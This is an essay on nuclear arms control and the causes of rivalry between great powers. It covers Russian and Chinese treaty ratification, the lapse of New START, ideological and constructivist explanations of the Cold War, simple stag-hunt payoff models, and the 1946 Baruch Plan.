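In Russia both houses of parliament must approve arms treaties, and in the 1990s the lower house, the Duma, held up START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996, but Boris Yeltsin could not get it through the Duma, where Communists were the largest party. Deputies objected to the cost of replacing the missiles and to the enlargement of NATO, and they postponed the treaty again when the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998 and Yugoslavia in 1999.

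A friendlier Duma approved START II in April 2000, a few weeks after Vladimir Putin won the presidency, but made the treaty conditional on the United States staying in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. When the United States withdrew from that treaty under Bush in 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which never took effect.

Since then the Russian parliament has mostly followed the president. Both houses approved the extension of New START in a single day in January 2021. In 2023 the Duma voted unanimously to revoke Russia's ratification of the test ban, after Putin suggested that Russia mirror the United States, which had never ratified it. The 1999 American vote against the treaty gave Putin a justification 24 years later, though he may have had other reasons.

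China signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. Chinese officials have said for years that the legislature is considering the treaty. But the Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides on ratification, so the committee could not have held it up for so long against the leadership's wishes. The delay looks like the leadership's choice, probably to wait for the United States.

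Generals can limit what an autocrat signs if he needs their support. Soviet officials later recalled that Brezhnev had to argue with his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, before he could accept the terms of an arms agreement at Vladivostok in 1974. Xi Jinping may face similar resistance from Chinese generals, but outsiders cannot see it. If Chinese diplomats said the army would never accept a limit on warheads, American negotiators would have no good way to tell whether this was true.

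### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), it had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic stopped them in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. In October a Kremlin spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous and said future talks would have to take account of British and French weapons.

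Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. He met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the three leaders' first summit. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Beijing still insists on deep American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits of its own, Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*. Xi did propose regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis.

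The disagreement over whether China must take part explains the lack of a replacement for New START better than the Senate's two-thirds rule does. No legislature voted to let the treaty lapse. It permitted only one extension, which Biden and Putin used in 2021, so a full replacement would have needed the votes of 67 senators. Expecting to lose such a vote can discourage a president from negotiating, but Trump should find ratification easy, since most Democrats support arms treaties and many Republicans would follow him. He could also have accepted the Russian offer without the Senate, much as Carter and Reagan observed the unratified SALT II treaty.

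## Was the Cold War a conflict of ideologies rather than of fears?

Two governments can fail to make peace because they fear each other, because lobbies, voters or senators block an agreement, or because they want incompatible things. In 2001 Jervis concluded that incompatible aims were the main problem between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both sides doubted that the world could stay divided indefinitely between two social systems.

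### Why better diplomacy might not have ended it

Jervis thinks nobody could have reassured Stalin without making unacceptable concessions. After the Second World War Stalin put pressure on Turkey and northern Iran, and he held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. He might have felt safe if American power had left Western Europe and much of the continent had become like Finland, which governed itself but deferred to Moscow on foreign policy. No reasonable offer would have persuaded him to accept a world where only capitalists knew how to build nuclear weapons. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his repression at home.

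This evidence could reflect ideology, Stalin's character or both. Communist doctrine taught him that capitalist states were bound to be hostile, but he also had his own colleagues killed as rivals. His successors provide a better test because they were less suspicious but still wouldn't accept the world as it was. In Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet Union did not impose communism on anyone but that communism would triumph. He said conflict was inevitable if Kennedy meant to confine it to the countries that already had it. In January 1967 the Politburo adopted a memorandum in which the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said communism's spread could not be stopped. Soviet leaders would not risk what they already had, but in the late 1970s they still thought it their duty to help locally started revolutions in Africa.

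American leaders would gladly have kept each side's sphere of influence as it was. They tried to shrink the Soviet sphere anyway because they did not believe the two spheres would stay fixed. NSC 20/4, a 1948 paper that set out the first official American aims in the Cold War, called for reducing Soviet power and changing how Moscow dealt with other countries. A 1952 planning paper predicted that one side would gain and the other decline. Americans also believed that if one country fell to communism, allies would lose heart and enemies would press harder elsewhere. Soviet leaders could not easily tell these defensive efforts from expansion.

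Jervis calls the American motives defensive, but ideology helps explain why Americans felt endangered. The United States could survive a first strike and retaliate, so it had little military reason to fear a Marxist government in Angola. Kennedy's adviser Walt Rostow doubted in a 1962 report that American democracy could survive as "a beleaguered island in a totalitarian sea" (quoted in Haas 2012, *Ideologies and International Relations*). Anyone who believes this will see a distant revolution as a threat to the United States.

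Jervis concludes that the root of the Cold War was "at best" a clash of social systems, with elements of a deep security dilemma. But a deep security dilemma requires two sides that would give up expansion in return for safety, and his own evidence suggests that Soviet leaders would not have done so. The term therefore fits the American side better than the Soviet one.

The security dilemma fits the arms competition best, and here he makes an exception. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate after a first strike, from the mid-1960s, leaders on both sides feared falling behind more than they hoped to gain from being ahead. The details of the nuclear balance did not affect their behaviour in crises. With more empathy and ingenuity, he thinks, they could have found a common interest in limiting their weapons, even if the conflict between the two systems had no solution. He says much the same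 of Europe, where the outlines of an acceptable settlement existed by the early 1950s but governments took almost 25 years to formalise it.

### How ideology changes the stag hunt

Ideology can change the stag hunt described earlier in several ways.

Ideology can set a state's goals, as the British scholar Nigel Gould-Davies argued in 1999. A government that cares enough about spreading its system will compete even if it is certain that its rival won't, as will a ruling coalition that profits from arms.

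Ideology can also influence who looks threatening. In a 2005 book on the great powers from 1789 to 1989, Mark Haas argues that the further apart two leaders' political principles are, the more likely each is to assume the worst about the other's intentions. A government might put the chance of restraint at 80 per cent for a like-minded state and 50 per cent for an ideological enemy that has behaved the same way. Since the threshold is two thirds, it would trust the first and arm against the second.

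He finds that parties within one country often see the same foreign state very differently at the same time, and that the parties closest to it in ideology fear it least. This is good evidence that ideology matters, because the foreign state is equally powerful whichever party is looking at it.

Finally, a rival's success can endanger rulers at home. In the 1930s many French and British conservatives feared that an alliance with the Soviet Union would encourage communists in their own countries. French prime minister Léon Blum complained that this fear was neutralising the fear of Germany. Soviet rulers, in turn, worried that citizens who saw Western life would lose faith in communism. If peaceful contact with the West lowers the value of mutual restraint to Soviet rulers from 4 to 2.5, they do better by arming while the West shows restraint, which is worth 3 to them.

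Inspections and conciliatory gestures can correct a mistaken view of a rival's intentions, but they can't reduce a government's ambitions or make rulers feel safe from their own citizens.

### Can a state show that it only wants safety?

Schweller objects that the security dilemma leaves out states that want more than safety. If every state wanted only safety, and all of them knew it, none would have much to fear. He thought scholars had therefore built a theory of conflict that ignored the states that cause it. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) argues that states that want more than safety often join the stronger side for a share of the gains. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was already collapsing.

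Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, also rejects the assumption that states pursue security. He points out that a state can survive under many different policies, so competition doesn't force it to put safety first.

Glaser replies that the dilemma can arise without a greedy state, because uncertainty about whether one exists is enough. *Rational Theory of International Politics* treats motives as a variable, so a state's best strategy depends on its own motives, its military means and what it knows about its adversary's motives. This answers Schweller's objection, but as Glaser (2003) accepts in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, his kind of theory takes motives as given, and a fuller one would have to explain where they come from. Ideology is an obvious candidate for the source of those motives.

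The right response to a greedy state depends on whether it is also afraid. Restraint towards a greedy but insecure state may still help, because it may reduce that state's fear more than it weakens the other side's ability to deter it. In his view, unilateral concessions to a greedy state that already feels secure are always a mistake.

A state can try to reveal its motives with a costly signal, such as giving up the tanks it would need for an invasion. How much this reassures a rival depends on what the rival already believes. Suppose a state that would hold back from invading makes such a cut nine times in ten, and a state that would invade makes it three times in ten. A rival that saw a 50% chance that the state would hold back should raise its estimate to 75% after the cut, while a rival that saw a 10% chance should raise it only to 25%.

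| Rival's estimate before the cut | After one cut | After a second cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% |

The more trusting rival passes the two-thirds threshold after one cut in tanks, while the suspicious one needs two. But a government that holds as doctrine that the enemy makes concessions only as a trick will consider cuts equally likely from either kind of state, so no number of them will change its view of which kind it faces.

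In a critique of Glaser's theory, Mearsheimer denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* makes the less extreme argument that the optimists have given an incomplete account of what changing a military posture can achieve.

Ideological aims are even harder to disown than military ones. In 1943 Stalin dissolved the Communist International, the body through which Moscow directed foreign communist parties, partly to reassure his wartime allies. He gave up little by doing so, since the parties still followed Moscow's lead, and in 1947 he set up a successor.

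### Enemies who cooperated and comrades who fought

The split between the two largest communist states is evidence that ideology did not decide who was an enemy. The Soviet Union gave China massive aid in the 1950s, and Haas cites internal documents to show that shared belief was an important motive. But in March 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers were killing each other on the Ussuri River. Fear between two powerful neighbours with a very long border easily explains the fighting.

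Ideology also contributed to the Sino-Soviet split. Mao accused Khrushchev of betraying the revolution, and both parties claimed to speak for the same movement. A doctrine that recognises only one correct line gives its followers a reason to fight over who decides it, which liberal democracies don't have to the same degree. But a theory that predicts hostility both between states that share an ideology and between states that don't can explain almost anything. Its supporters need to say in advance which shared beliefs bring states together and which divide them.

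The American opening to China is stronger evidence against the ideological explanation. In 1972 Nixon told Mao that China's policy towards the world mattered, not its "internal political philosophy". China was then in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and very unlike the United States, but both countries feared the Soviet Union.

Haas doesn't claim that ideological enemies never cooperate, only that they need a stronger reason. Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, adds that it depends partly on how vulnerable a regime is to ideological change at home. Nixon had little cause to worry that his visit would turn Americans into Maoists. In the spring of 1939, by contrast, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, threatened to resign rather than sign an alliance with the Soviet Union, although Germany was obviously dangerous. Two years later, after Hitler attacked the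 Soviet Union, Britain made the alliance. Ideology may therefore have delayed cooperation at great cost without preventing it. (Chamberlain's government also had military reasons for hesitating, such as doubts about the Red Army after Stalin's purges.)

Ideological enemies can agree to limit their arms, as the superpowers did, but this doesn't show that agreements can end their rivalry. Someone who expected communism to triumph in the end still had a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war in the meantime. Nixon and Kissinger signed arms agreements with Moscow while they worked to reduce its influence in the Middle East. Both policies fit Jervis's view that the superpowers could limit their weapons without settling their rivalry.

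### Did leaders believe it or use it?

Governments that act out of interest often describe their actions in terms of principle, so Kramer (1999), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, asks whether ideology changed how the superpowers behaved. One of his cases is Stalin's approval of North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. The historians John Gaddis and Odd Arne Westad both attribute this decision to ideology, but their explanations are incompatible. Gaddis thinks Mao's victory filled Stalin with revolutionary enthusiasm, while Westad thinks it made him afraid of looking less revolutionary than Mao.

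Kramer explains Stalin's decision without relying on ideology or fear. Stalin repeatedly refused to let the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, invade the South in 1949. He changed his mind after the United States had let the communists win in China and a speech by Dean Acheson had left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. He then manoeuvred Mao into approving the invasion, and warned Kim that he would not "lift a finger" if the Americans fought back. This looks like someone seeking influence at low risk. But this account explains when and how Stalin acted better than why he wanted a communist Korea, and a cautious believer in communism would have taken the same precautions.

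The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 is also ambiguous. Moscow justified it by saying that the fate of each communist country concerned all the others. In private, Politburo members worried just as much about the military alliance. Gromyko warned that Czechoslovakia could become "a second Romania" and that the alliance would then collapse. But the Soviet Union never invaded Romania, which had an independent foreign policy while keeping strict communist rule at home. The comparison suggests that reform inside Czechoslovakia mattered, though Czechoslovakia also bordered West Germany, whereas Romania bordered no NATO country.

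Leaders used ideology in private as well as in speeches, which suggests it was more than a cover. Gromyko wrote his 1967 memorandum for the Politburo, which did not need propaganda. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, privately told an American correspondent that Western concessions would only bring further demands. According to Haas, he said the root cause was Moscow's belief that communism and capitalism were bound to come into conflict. Litvinov had lost influence and may have been bitter, but he took a serious risk by talking this way.

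Sincere beliefs can still follow from interests. Jack Snyder attributes Khrushchev's odd mixture of revolution and détente to his need to hold a coalition together, rather than to his convictions. The end of the Cold War raises the same problem. Jervis thinks it was no coincidence that the Cold War ended only after Mikhail Gorbachev stopped seeing world politics as class struggle. But Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in global production put much more material pressure on Soviet policy than scholars had thought. If that pressure led Gorbachev to change his ideas, and the new ideas led him to stop competing, then both were necessary. More documents may not resolve this. Kramer doubts that even the most secret papers always reveal why leaders acted.

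### The United States and China

China and the United States have had different political systems since 1949, so the difference alone can't explain why their relations have sometimes been good and sometimes bad. Jie (2020), in *The emerging ideological security dilemma between China and the U.S.*, suggests that two things decide how much it matters. One is whether the countries have a shared strategic purpose, and the other is whether China is developing in the way Americans hope. Jie teaches at Peking University. His account of the period since 1979 looks roughly like this:

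| Period | Shared strategic purpose | American hopes for change in China | Friction over ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 to mid-1980s | Strong, against the Soviet Union | High | Minimal |
| Early 1990s | Weak | Low, after the Tiananmen killings | High |
| Late 1990s | Weak | Reviving, as China prepared to join the World Trade Organization | Lower |
| 2001–08 | Stronger, against terrorism | High | Low |
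| 2017–20 | Weak | Low | Rising |

Friction was high or rising only when both the purpose and the hopes were missing. Five periods is a small sample, though, and trade gave both governments another reason to get along in the late 1990s.

Jie thinks each government is now mainly defending its own system but suspects the other of trying to undermine it. In 2017 Xi Jinping warned his party of a "war without the smoke of gunpowder" over ideology. Americans worry about Chinese political influence in the United States and about Chinese surveillance equipment, which Washington says strengthens authoritarian governments abroad. Defence and attack are even harder to tell apart in ideology than in weapons. When Xi defends China's path to people at home, he may also make it more attractive elsewhere.

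Jie cites Xi's promise that China will not ask other countries to copy its model, and a 2019 government paper that repeats it, as evidence that China does not want to spread its system. This is weak evidence, because a government that did want to export its system could say the same. His better argument is that Beijing defends its own path by denying that any model suits every country, which makes it awkward for Beijing to prescribe one. The Soviet Union did not have this difficulty, because it claimed to know where all of history was going.

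Jie reports that Aaron Friedberg and Hal Brands, two American scholars who favour a tougher policy towards China, see ideology as a real part of the competition but also as a useful way to mobilise the public for a long contest. Bellin (2025), in *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War*, uses the First World War to argue against reducing the tension between the United States and China to ideology. He puts more weight on the anxieties that arise when one power rises and another feels its position slipping. For Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, the practical question is whether China is greedy or insecure. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but deterrence can make an insecure one more dangerous.

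Changes of government in Washington provide a rough test of whether ideology drives the American rivalry with China. President Biden described a struggle between democracies and autocracies, language that also appeared in American policy on AI. In his 2025 national security strategy, Trump disclaimed any wish to impose democracy on other countries. If ideology had been the main American motive, the rivalry should have eased considerably after this change, but the two countries were still preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. China offers no such test because the Communist Party has ruled throughout, though a democratic government in Beijing might well claim Taiwan too.

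## Is rivalry something states make rather than find?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones do. He made this comparison eleven years before North Korea tested its first bomb. Americans fear North Korea more because of what the United States and North Korea have come to expect from each other.

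Wendt is a constructivist. Constructivists hold that states' interests, and their roles as friends or enemies, come largely from how they have treated each other. Britain is now America's friend, but British soldiers burned the White House in 1814, and the US Army still had a plan for war with the British Empire in 1930. Neither country has ever answered to a higher authority, so anarchy alone cannot explain why their relationship changed.

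### How strangers become enemies

Realists assume that anarchy, the absence of a world government, forces each state to look after itself, and they think competition for power and safety follows. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is What States Make of it*, replies that states learned to look after themselves from dealing with one another. He imagines two states that have never met and that want to survive but not to conquer. One makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down arms, and the other has to guess what it means and respond. The first state then has to interpret that response. After enough exchanges, each has a settled view of the other and of its own role.

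A realist would advise both to assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answers that no society could exist if people acted on everything that might possibly happen. They act on what is likely, and they learn this from what others do. If aliens arrived in one spaceship and seemed to come in peace, he thinks we would stay alert but try to reassure them. If they arrived in a thousand and destroyed New York, we would fight. (Many governments would surely start building weapons after the friendly visit too, and the aliens might notice.)

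Whether two states become rivals can depend on how one of them interprets a single gesture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each puts the chance of the other's restraint at 70 per cent, just above the two-thirds threshold in the stag hunt. A friendly move raises the other side's estimate by ten points, and a hostile one lowers it by ten. The first state then sends warships on a visit. If the second thinks the visit is friendly, its estimate rises to 80 and it holds back, which makes the first more trusting too. If it thinks the visit is a threat, its estimate falls to 60 and it arms. That lowers the first state's estimate to 60, so it also arms, and after two more rounds both are at 40. Both cases start with the same weapons and the same anarchy, and differ only in how the second state interprets the visit. Wendt calls such rivalries self-fulfilling prophecies, and critics now say the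 same of talk of an AI race.

He accepts that a single aggressive state can force others to compete: "One predator will best a hundred pacifists". But the damage depends on whether the other states already trust each other when it appears. If they don't, they will struggle to unite against it, but if they do, they may defend its first victim together, as many did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

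How other states should respond also depends on where the aggression comes from. If it comes entirely from inside the state, others must keep competing until somebody defeats that state or it changes from within. If it comes partly from past mistreatment, reassurance might work. Wendt suggests Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as possible examples of the second kind, but appeasement did not satisfy Hitler, and Jervis doubts that anyone could have reassured Stalin.

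### Enemies, rivals and friends

In his 1999 book *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt distinguishes three cultures of anarchy, in which states treat each other as enemies, rivals or friends. These cultures roughly match three security systems in his 1992 article, in which a state respectively sees another's gain as its own loss, doesn't care about it, or shares in it.

The stag hunt can represent this difference if we assume that a state subtracts half of an enemy's payoff from its own, ignores a rival's, and adds half of a friend's.

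| Role of the other state | What it is expected to do | Chance of its restraint needed for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Conquer or destroy if it can | No chance is high enough |
| Rival | Compete and sometimes fight, but accept the other's right to exist | Above 67% |
| Friend | Settle disputes without war and help against attackers | Above 33% |

A state facing a friend gets 6 if both hold back, 1.5 if only the friend arms, and 3 if the state itself arms, whatever the friend does. Arming is always better against an enemy, because it yields 3 instead of 2 if the enemy holds back and 1 instead of −1.5 if the enemy arms. The weapons cost the same in all three rows. Economists call such preferences interdependent utilities, as Wendt notes, but they usually take them as given. Wendt wants to explain how dealings between states produce them.

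States can follow the rules of a culture because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think the rules are right. A state that leaves its neighbour alone only because it fears a stronger power may attack once that power leaves. In 1992 Wendt thought that NATO's members would not start to fear each other again after the Soviet threat had gone if they had other reasons to identify with each other. Mearsheimer had warned in 1990 that Europe could return to its old rivalries if the superpowers withdrew.

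More than thirty years later, France and Germany are not arming against each other. Germany has greatly increased its military spending since 2022, and most of its neighbours have welcomed the increase. These facts are good evidence for Wendt, but not conclusive, because American troops never left Europe and the neighbours now fear Russia.

### Does a state need an enemy?

Wendt's two strangers could have become friends, but David Campbell argues in *Writing Security* (1992) that states depend on foreign dangers to define themselves. A state's identity is never finished, and its officials keep producing it by telling citizens what is foreign and threatening. Campbell finds this in NSC-68, the paper that called for American rearmament in 1950. NSC-68 said that the country would face the problem of reconciling freedom with order even if there were no Soviet Union. Campbell reads the paper as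 describing what it meant to be American as well as what Moscow might do.

In a 2006 article, Jennifer Mitzen made a different claim, that states need ontological security, a stable sense of who they are, and get it from routines with other states. Even a hostile routine can provide it, so conflict "may benefit a state's identity even as it threatens its body" (quoted in Lewis-Jones). A state may therefore cling to a rivalry that it would be safer without. But it doesn't need an enemy, because a friendly routine could also provide that security.

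The disappearance of an enemy is a fair test of these two claims. Campbell would expect officials to find another danger, while Mitzen would expect a period of unease before the state settled into new routines. After the Soviet collapse, American officials warned about drugs and "rogue states", but they also cut military spending by about a third after inflation. The 1990s therefore fit Mitzen's claim somewhat better. Campbell's is also harder to refute, because officials always warn about some danger.

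Both claims treat a state rather like a person, but only people, such as its officials, can feel anxious. An officer who has spent thirty years preparing to fight Russia has a career to protect as well as an identity. To separate the two motives, historians would need to find people who defended the rivalry with neither money nor promotion at stake.

Lewis-Jones applies Mitzen's idea to nuclear weapons. Deterrence could destroy the states that rely on it, and their leaders know this, since Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war. He concludes that the desire to survive cannot explain why states keep the weapons. Nuclear states have come to see themselves as nuclear states, and disarmament would disturb that self-image. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

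The conclusion does not follow from leaders' knowledge of the risk. A government that sees a 5 per cent chance of destruction if it keeps its weapons and a 10 per cent chance if it gives them up will keep them to survive. South Africa, which dismantled six bombs around 1990, does not settle the matter either. It had recently withdrawn its troops from the war in Angola, and white minority rule was ending, so the threat and the country's identity changed together.

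Lewis-Jones hopes that liberal states will disarm once they see that threatening to destroy cities contradicts their principles. But the United States, Britain and France have lived with this contradiction for decades with little visible discomfort. More realistically, he accepts that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security.

### Ideas about time

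Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), of MGIMO University in Moscow, look for the obstacle to action on global threats in how people imagine the future. In *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, they argue that a world of sovereign states depends on the belief that time will go on indefinitely. Medieval rulers used the belief that the world would soon end to justify universal empires, while absolutist France and early modern England banned apocalyptic prophecies. In their view, nuclear weapons bring back the idea that human time could end, and with it a reason to limit sovereignty.

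Officials who work within the state system tend to reinterpret a global threat as something humanity can live with forever, which Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) call "eternalization" in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. One way is to deny that an all-out nuclear war would be catastrophic, as the strategist Herman Kahn did. Another is to expect a technical solution, such as Reagan's missile shield. Uchaev and Kvartalnov use this tendency to explain why appeals on behalf of humanity failed in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–92.

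The two scholars find some support among campaigners. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of human extinction and called for limits on sovereignty. The campaigners behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons stress suffering and illegality instead, and largely do not challenge sovereignty. But the writer Jonathan Schell, who had also warned of extinction, later argued for disarmament without a world state. The two scholars also concede that China and pre-Christian Rome built universal empires without expecting time to end.

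Their explanation accounts less well for success. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The same sovereign states, presumably with the same idea of time, were failing to agree on climate change. Factors present in both cases cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed, though they might explain why people underestimate such threats in general.

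### Can one state ever be sure of another?

Constructivism spread quickly in the 1990s, but Finnemore and Wendt recall in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* that supporters of existing theories remained confident in their own tools.

Mearsheimer's main objection was that no state can be certain that another will not attack. Wendt agrees, but says he can't be certain of walking safely to class either. In the stag hunt, a state can trust another without being certain of it. It needs to be two-thirds sure, or about 86 per cent sure if misplaced trust would mean destruction. Mearsheimer also pointed to the long record of states competing for power. Wendt replies that his theory predicts conflict as readily as peace, so wars do not refute it. He thinks realists have more trouble explaining why Norway and Sweden are not afraid of each other.

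Dale Copeland raised a harder objection in 2000. A government can hide its intentions, and even an honest one may give way to a successor with different aims. If identities are made, as Wendt says, they can also be remade for the worse. A state therefore has reason to keep its weapons however friendly the shared culture has become.

Wendt can give the same answer about probabilities, and the United States does not arm against the possibility of a hostile Britain. But Russia's history supports Copeland. A Western government that judged Gorbachev correctly in 1989 had learned very little about Vladimir Putin, who invaded Ukraine in 2022. A constructivist might reply that Western policies, such as the enlargement of NATO, helped make Russia hostile again. Even if they did, a Polish government in the 1990s had to decide whether to join NATO without knowing how Russia would later behave.

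Even if states made a rivalry, they may not be able to simply stop. Wendt says that social construction is "no guarantee" of change, because each side's expectations support the other's. In September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night. The old rule was only a convention, but no driver could safely have changed it alone. Drivers could switch together because the Swedish government ordered them to, and states have no authority above them that can do the same.

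Either of the two states that ended at 40 per cent would have to make three friendly moves to raise its rival's estimate back to 70 per cent. But at 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.6 and arming is worth 2.4, so its government would have to act against its own estimate of its interests each time.

### Why did the Cold War end?

Mikhail Gorbachev did make such moves. The stag hunt suggests three reasons why a Soviet leader in this position might have held back, and any one of them would have been enough:

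- He came to trust the West more. At an estimate of 70 per cent, restraint is worth 2.8 and arming 2.7.
- Arms became harder to afford. If they cost one more point, arming is worth only 1.4, against 1.6 for restraint.
- He felt safe even if the West took advantage. If nuclear weapons raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, restraint is worth 2.5, against 2.4 for arming.

Wendt emphasises the first reason. He credits Gorbachev's government with seeing that Soviet conduct had helped sustain the Cold War, and with reconsidering what the West wanted, as part of what Gorbachev called "new thinking". Wendt agrees with Mearsheimer that Soviet nuclear forces gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but thinks another leader might have responded to decline more aggressively.

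In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traces some of the new ideas to scientists who had met Western colleagues for decades at meetings such as the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov helped a private American group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Scientists also told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat an American missile shield much more cheaply than it could build its own. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on the shield a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

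Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth think economic decline was the main reason the Soviet Union cut back. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the military took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the economy, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. They point out that many conservatives in the party and army also accepted the need to cut back. If people who didn't share the new thinking reached the same conclusion, the new thinking was probably not the deciding factor.

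Robert English replied in 2002 that many of these conservatives went along out of party discipline. He also traced the reformers' ideas to intellectual circles of the 1950s and 1960s, well before the economy stagnated. In his view, economic decline made change attractive but did not determine what kind of change followed.

Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, regards such explanations as different points of entry into the same problem. Economic stagnation prompted reformers to look for ideas, for example, and those ideas needed a leader who would adopt them. Some observations can still help to separate the explanations:

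- **Savings.** A government that only wanted to save money should have cut what cost most. Under the 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Moscow accepted inspections on its own soil. This saved little but reassured the West a great deal. The cut of 500,000 troops that Gorbachev announced in December 1988 fits both explanations.
- **Timing.** Soviet military spending apparently kept growing until about 1988, three years into Gorbachev's rule, and fell as the economic crisis deepened. This favours Brooks and Wohlforth.
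- **Conservatives.** In August 1991 the defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Gorbachev, which suggests that their earlier agreement was shallow. But they acted mainly to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up, so it says less about what they thought of arms control.
- **Other declining states.** North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s, and it went on to build nuclear weapons.

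Economic decline therefore explains why some Soviet retreat was likely, but it doesn't explain very well why Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections and gave up Eastern Europe without using force. His ideas, and perhaps the scientists' advice, seem necessary to explain those decisions.

None of this explains why the West believed Gorbachev. Kydd attributes that belief to costly signals, such as the lopsided missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the release of Eastern Europe. Speeches alone had not been enough. In January 1989, six weeks after Gorbachev had promised the troop cuts, the new American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still said the Cold War was not over. By the end of that year communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe without Soviet intervention, and few Western officials still doubted that Soviet policy had really changed.

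In Kydd's account, Western governments wanted the same things throughout and changed only their estimate of Moscow. Wendt thinks interaction can change what states want. If Kydd is right, trust should disappear soon after the other side becomes threatening again, while a new shared identity should fade more slowly. Western governments turned against Russia quickly after 2022, which suggests that most of them had changed their beliefs about Russia without coming to identify with it.

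### Who speaks for humanity?

If states can make enemies of each other, they might also be able to build an identity that includes everyone. Hobson and Corry warn that someone would then have to decide who counts as humanity and what its protection requires. Europeans once classed some peoples as savages who belonged to nature, and liberal states have justified wars as a defence of human life. Hobson and Corry fear that security on behalf of humanity could become the project of a global elite that extends existing hierarchies.

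They also distinguish risks from threats. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk concerns the conditions that might make some future harm possible. Because there are far more such conditions than enemies, measures against them could spread almost without limit. As an example, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2019 argument about dangerous inventions they think leads towards surveillance of the whole planet.

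A state may reject a plan to protect humanity because of who would run it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. India never joined, and an adviser to its prime minister called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The five could have weakened this objection by accepting the same limits as everyone else, but India also worried about Chinese and Pakistani weapons, so equal rules might not have been enough.

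## What do the 1946 plan for atomic control and the ban on biological weapons show?

In 1946 the United States offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union then signed a treaty banning them and secretly expanded its own programme. Both attempts aimed to eliminate a weapon, so they are a harder test of the rival explanations than treaties that only limit numbers.

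### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study atomic control. David Lilienthal, who chaired a large public power company, led its expert advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. Their report started from the fact that the same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who finds a uranium plant can't tell how its owner will use it later.

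The advisers therefore wanted to take such plants away from governments. A United Nations body would own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). It would spread its plants among several countries so that nobody could seize a large lead if the scheme collapsed. The advisers also hoped to treat reactor fuel so that it could not easily be used in a bomb, but this proved impractical. They left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*. They also admitted that any such plan would probably end the American monopoly sooner, in a passage reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

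President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept much of the report but made several changes:

- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no member of the Security Council could veto it.
- A survey of uranium and other resources would come first, before the United States had revealed anything comparable.
- Private companies could carry on mining and refining.

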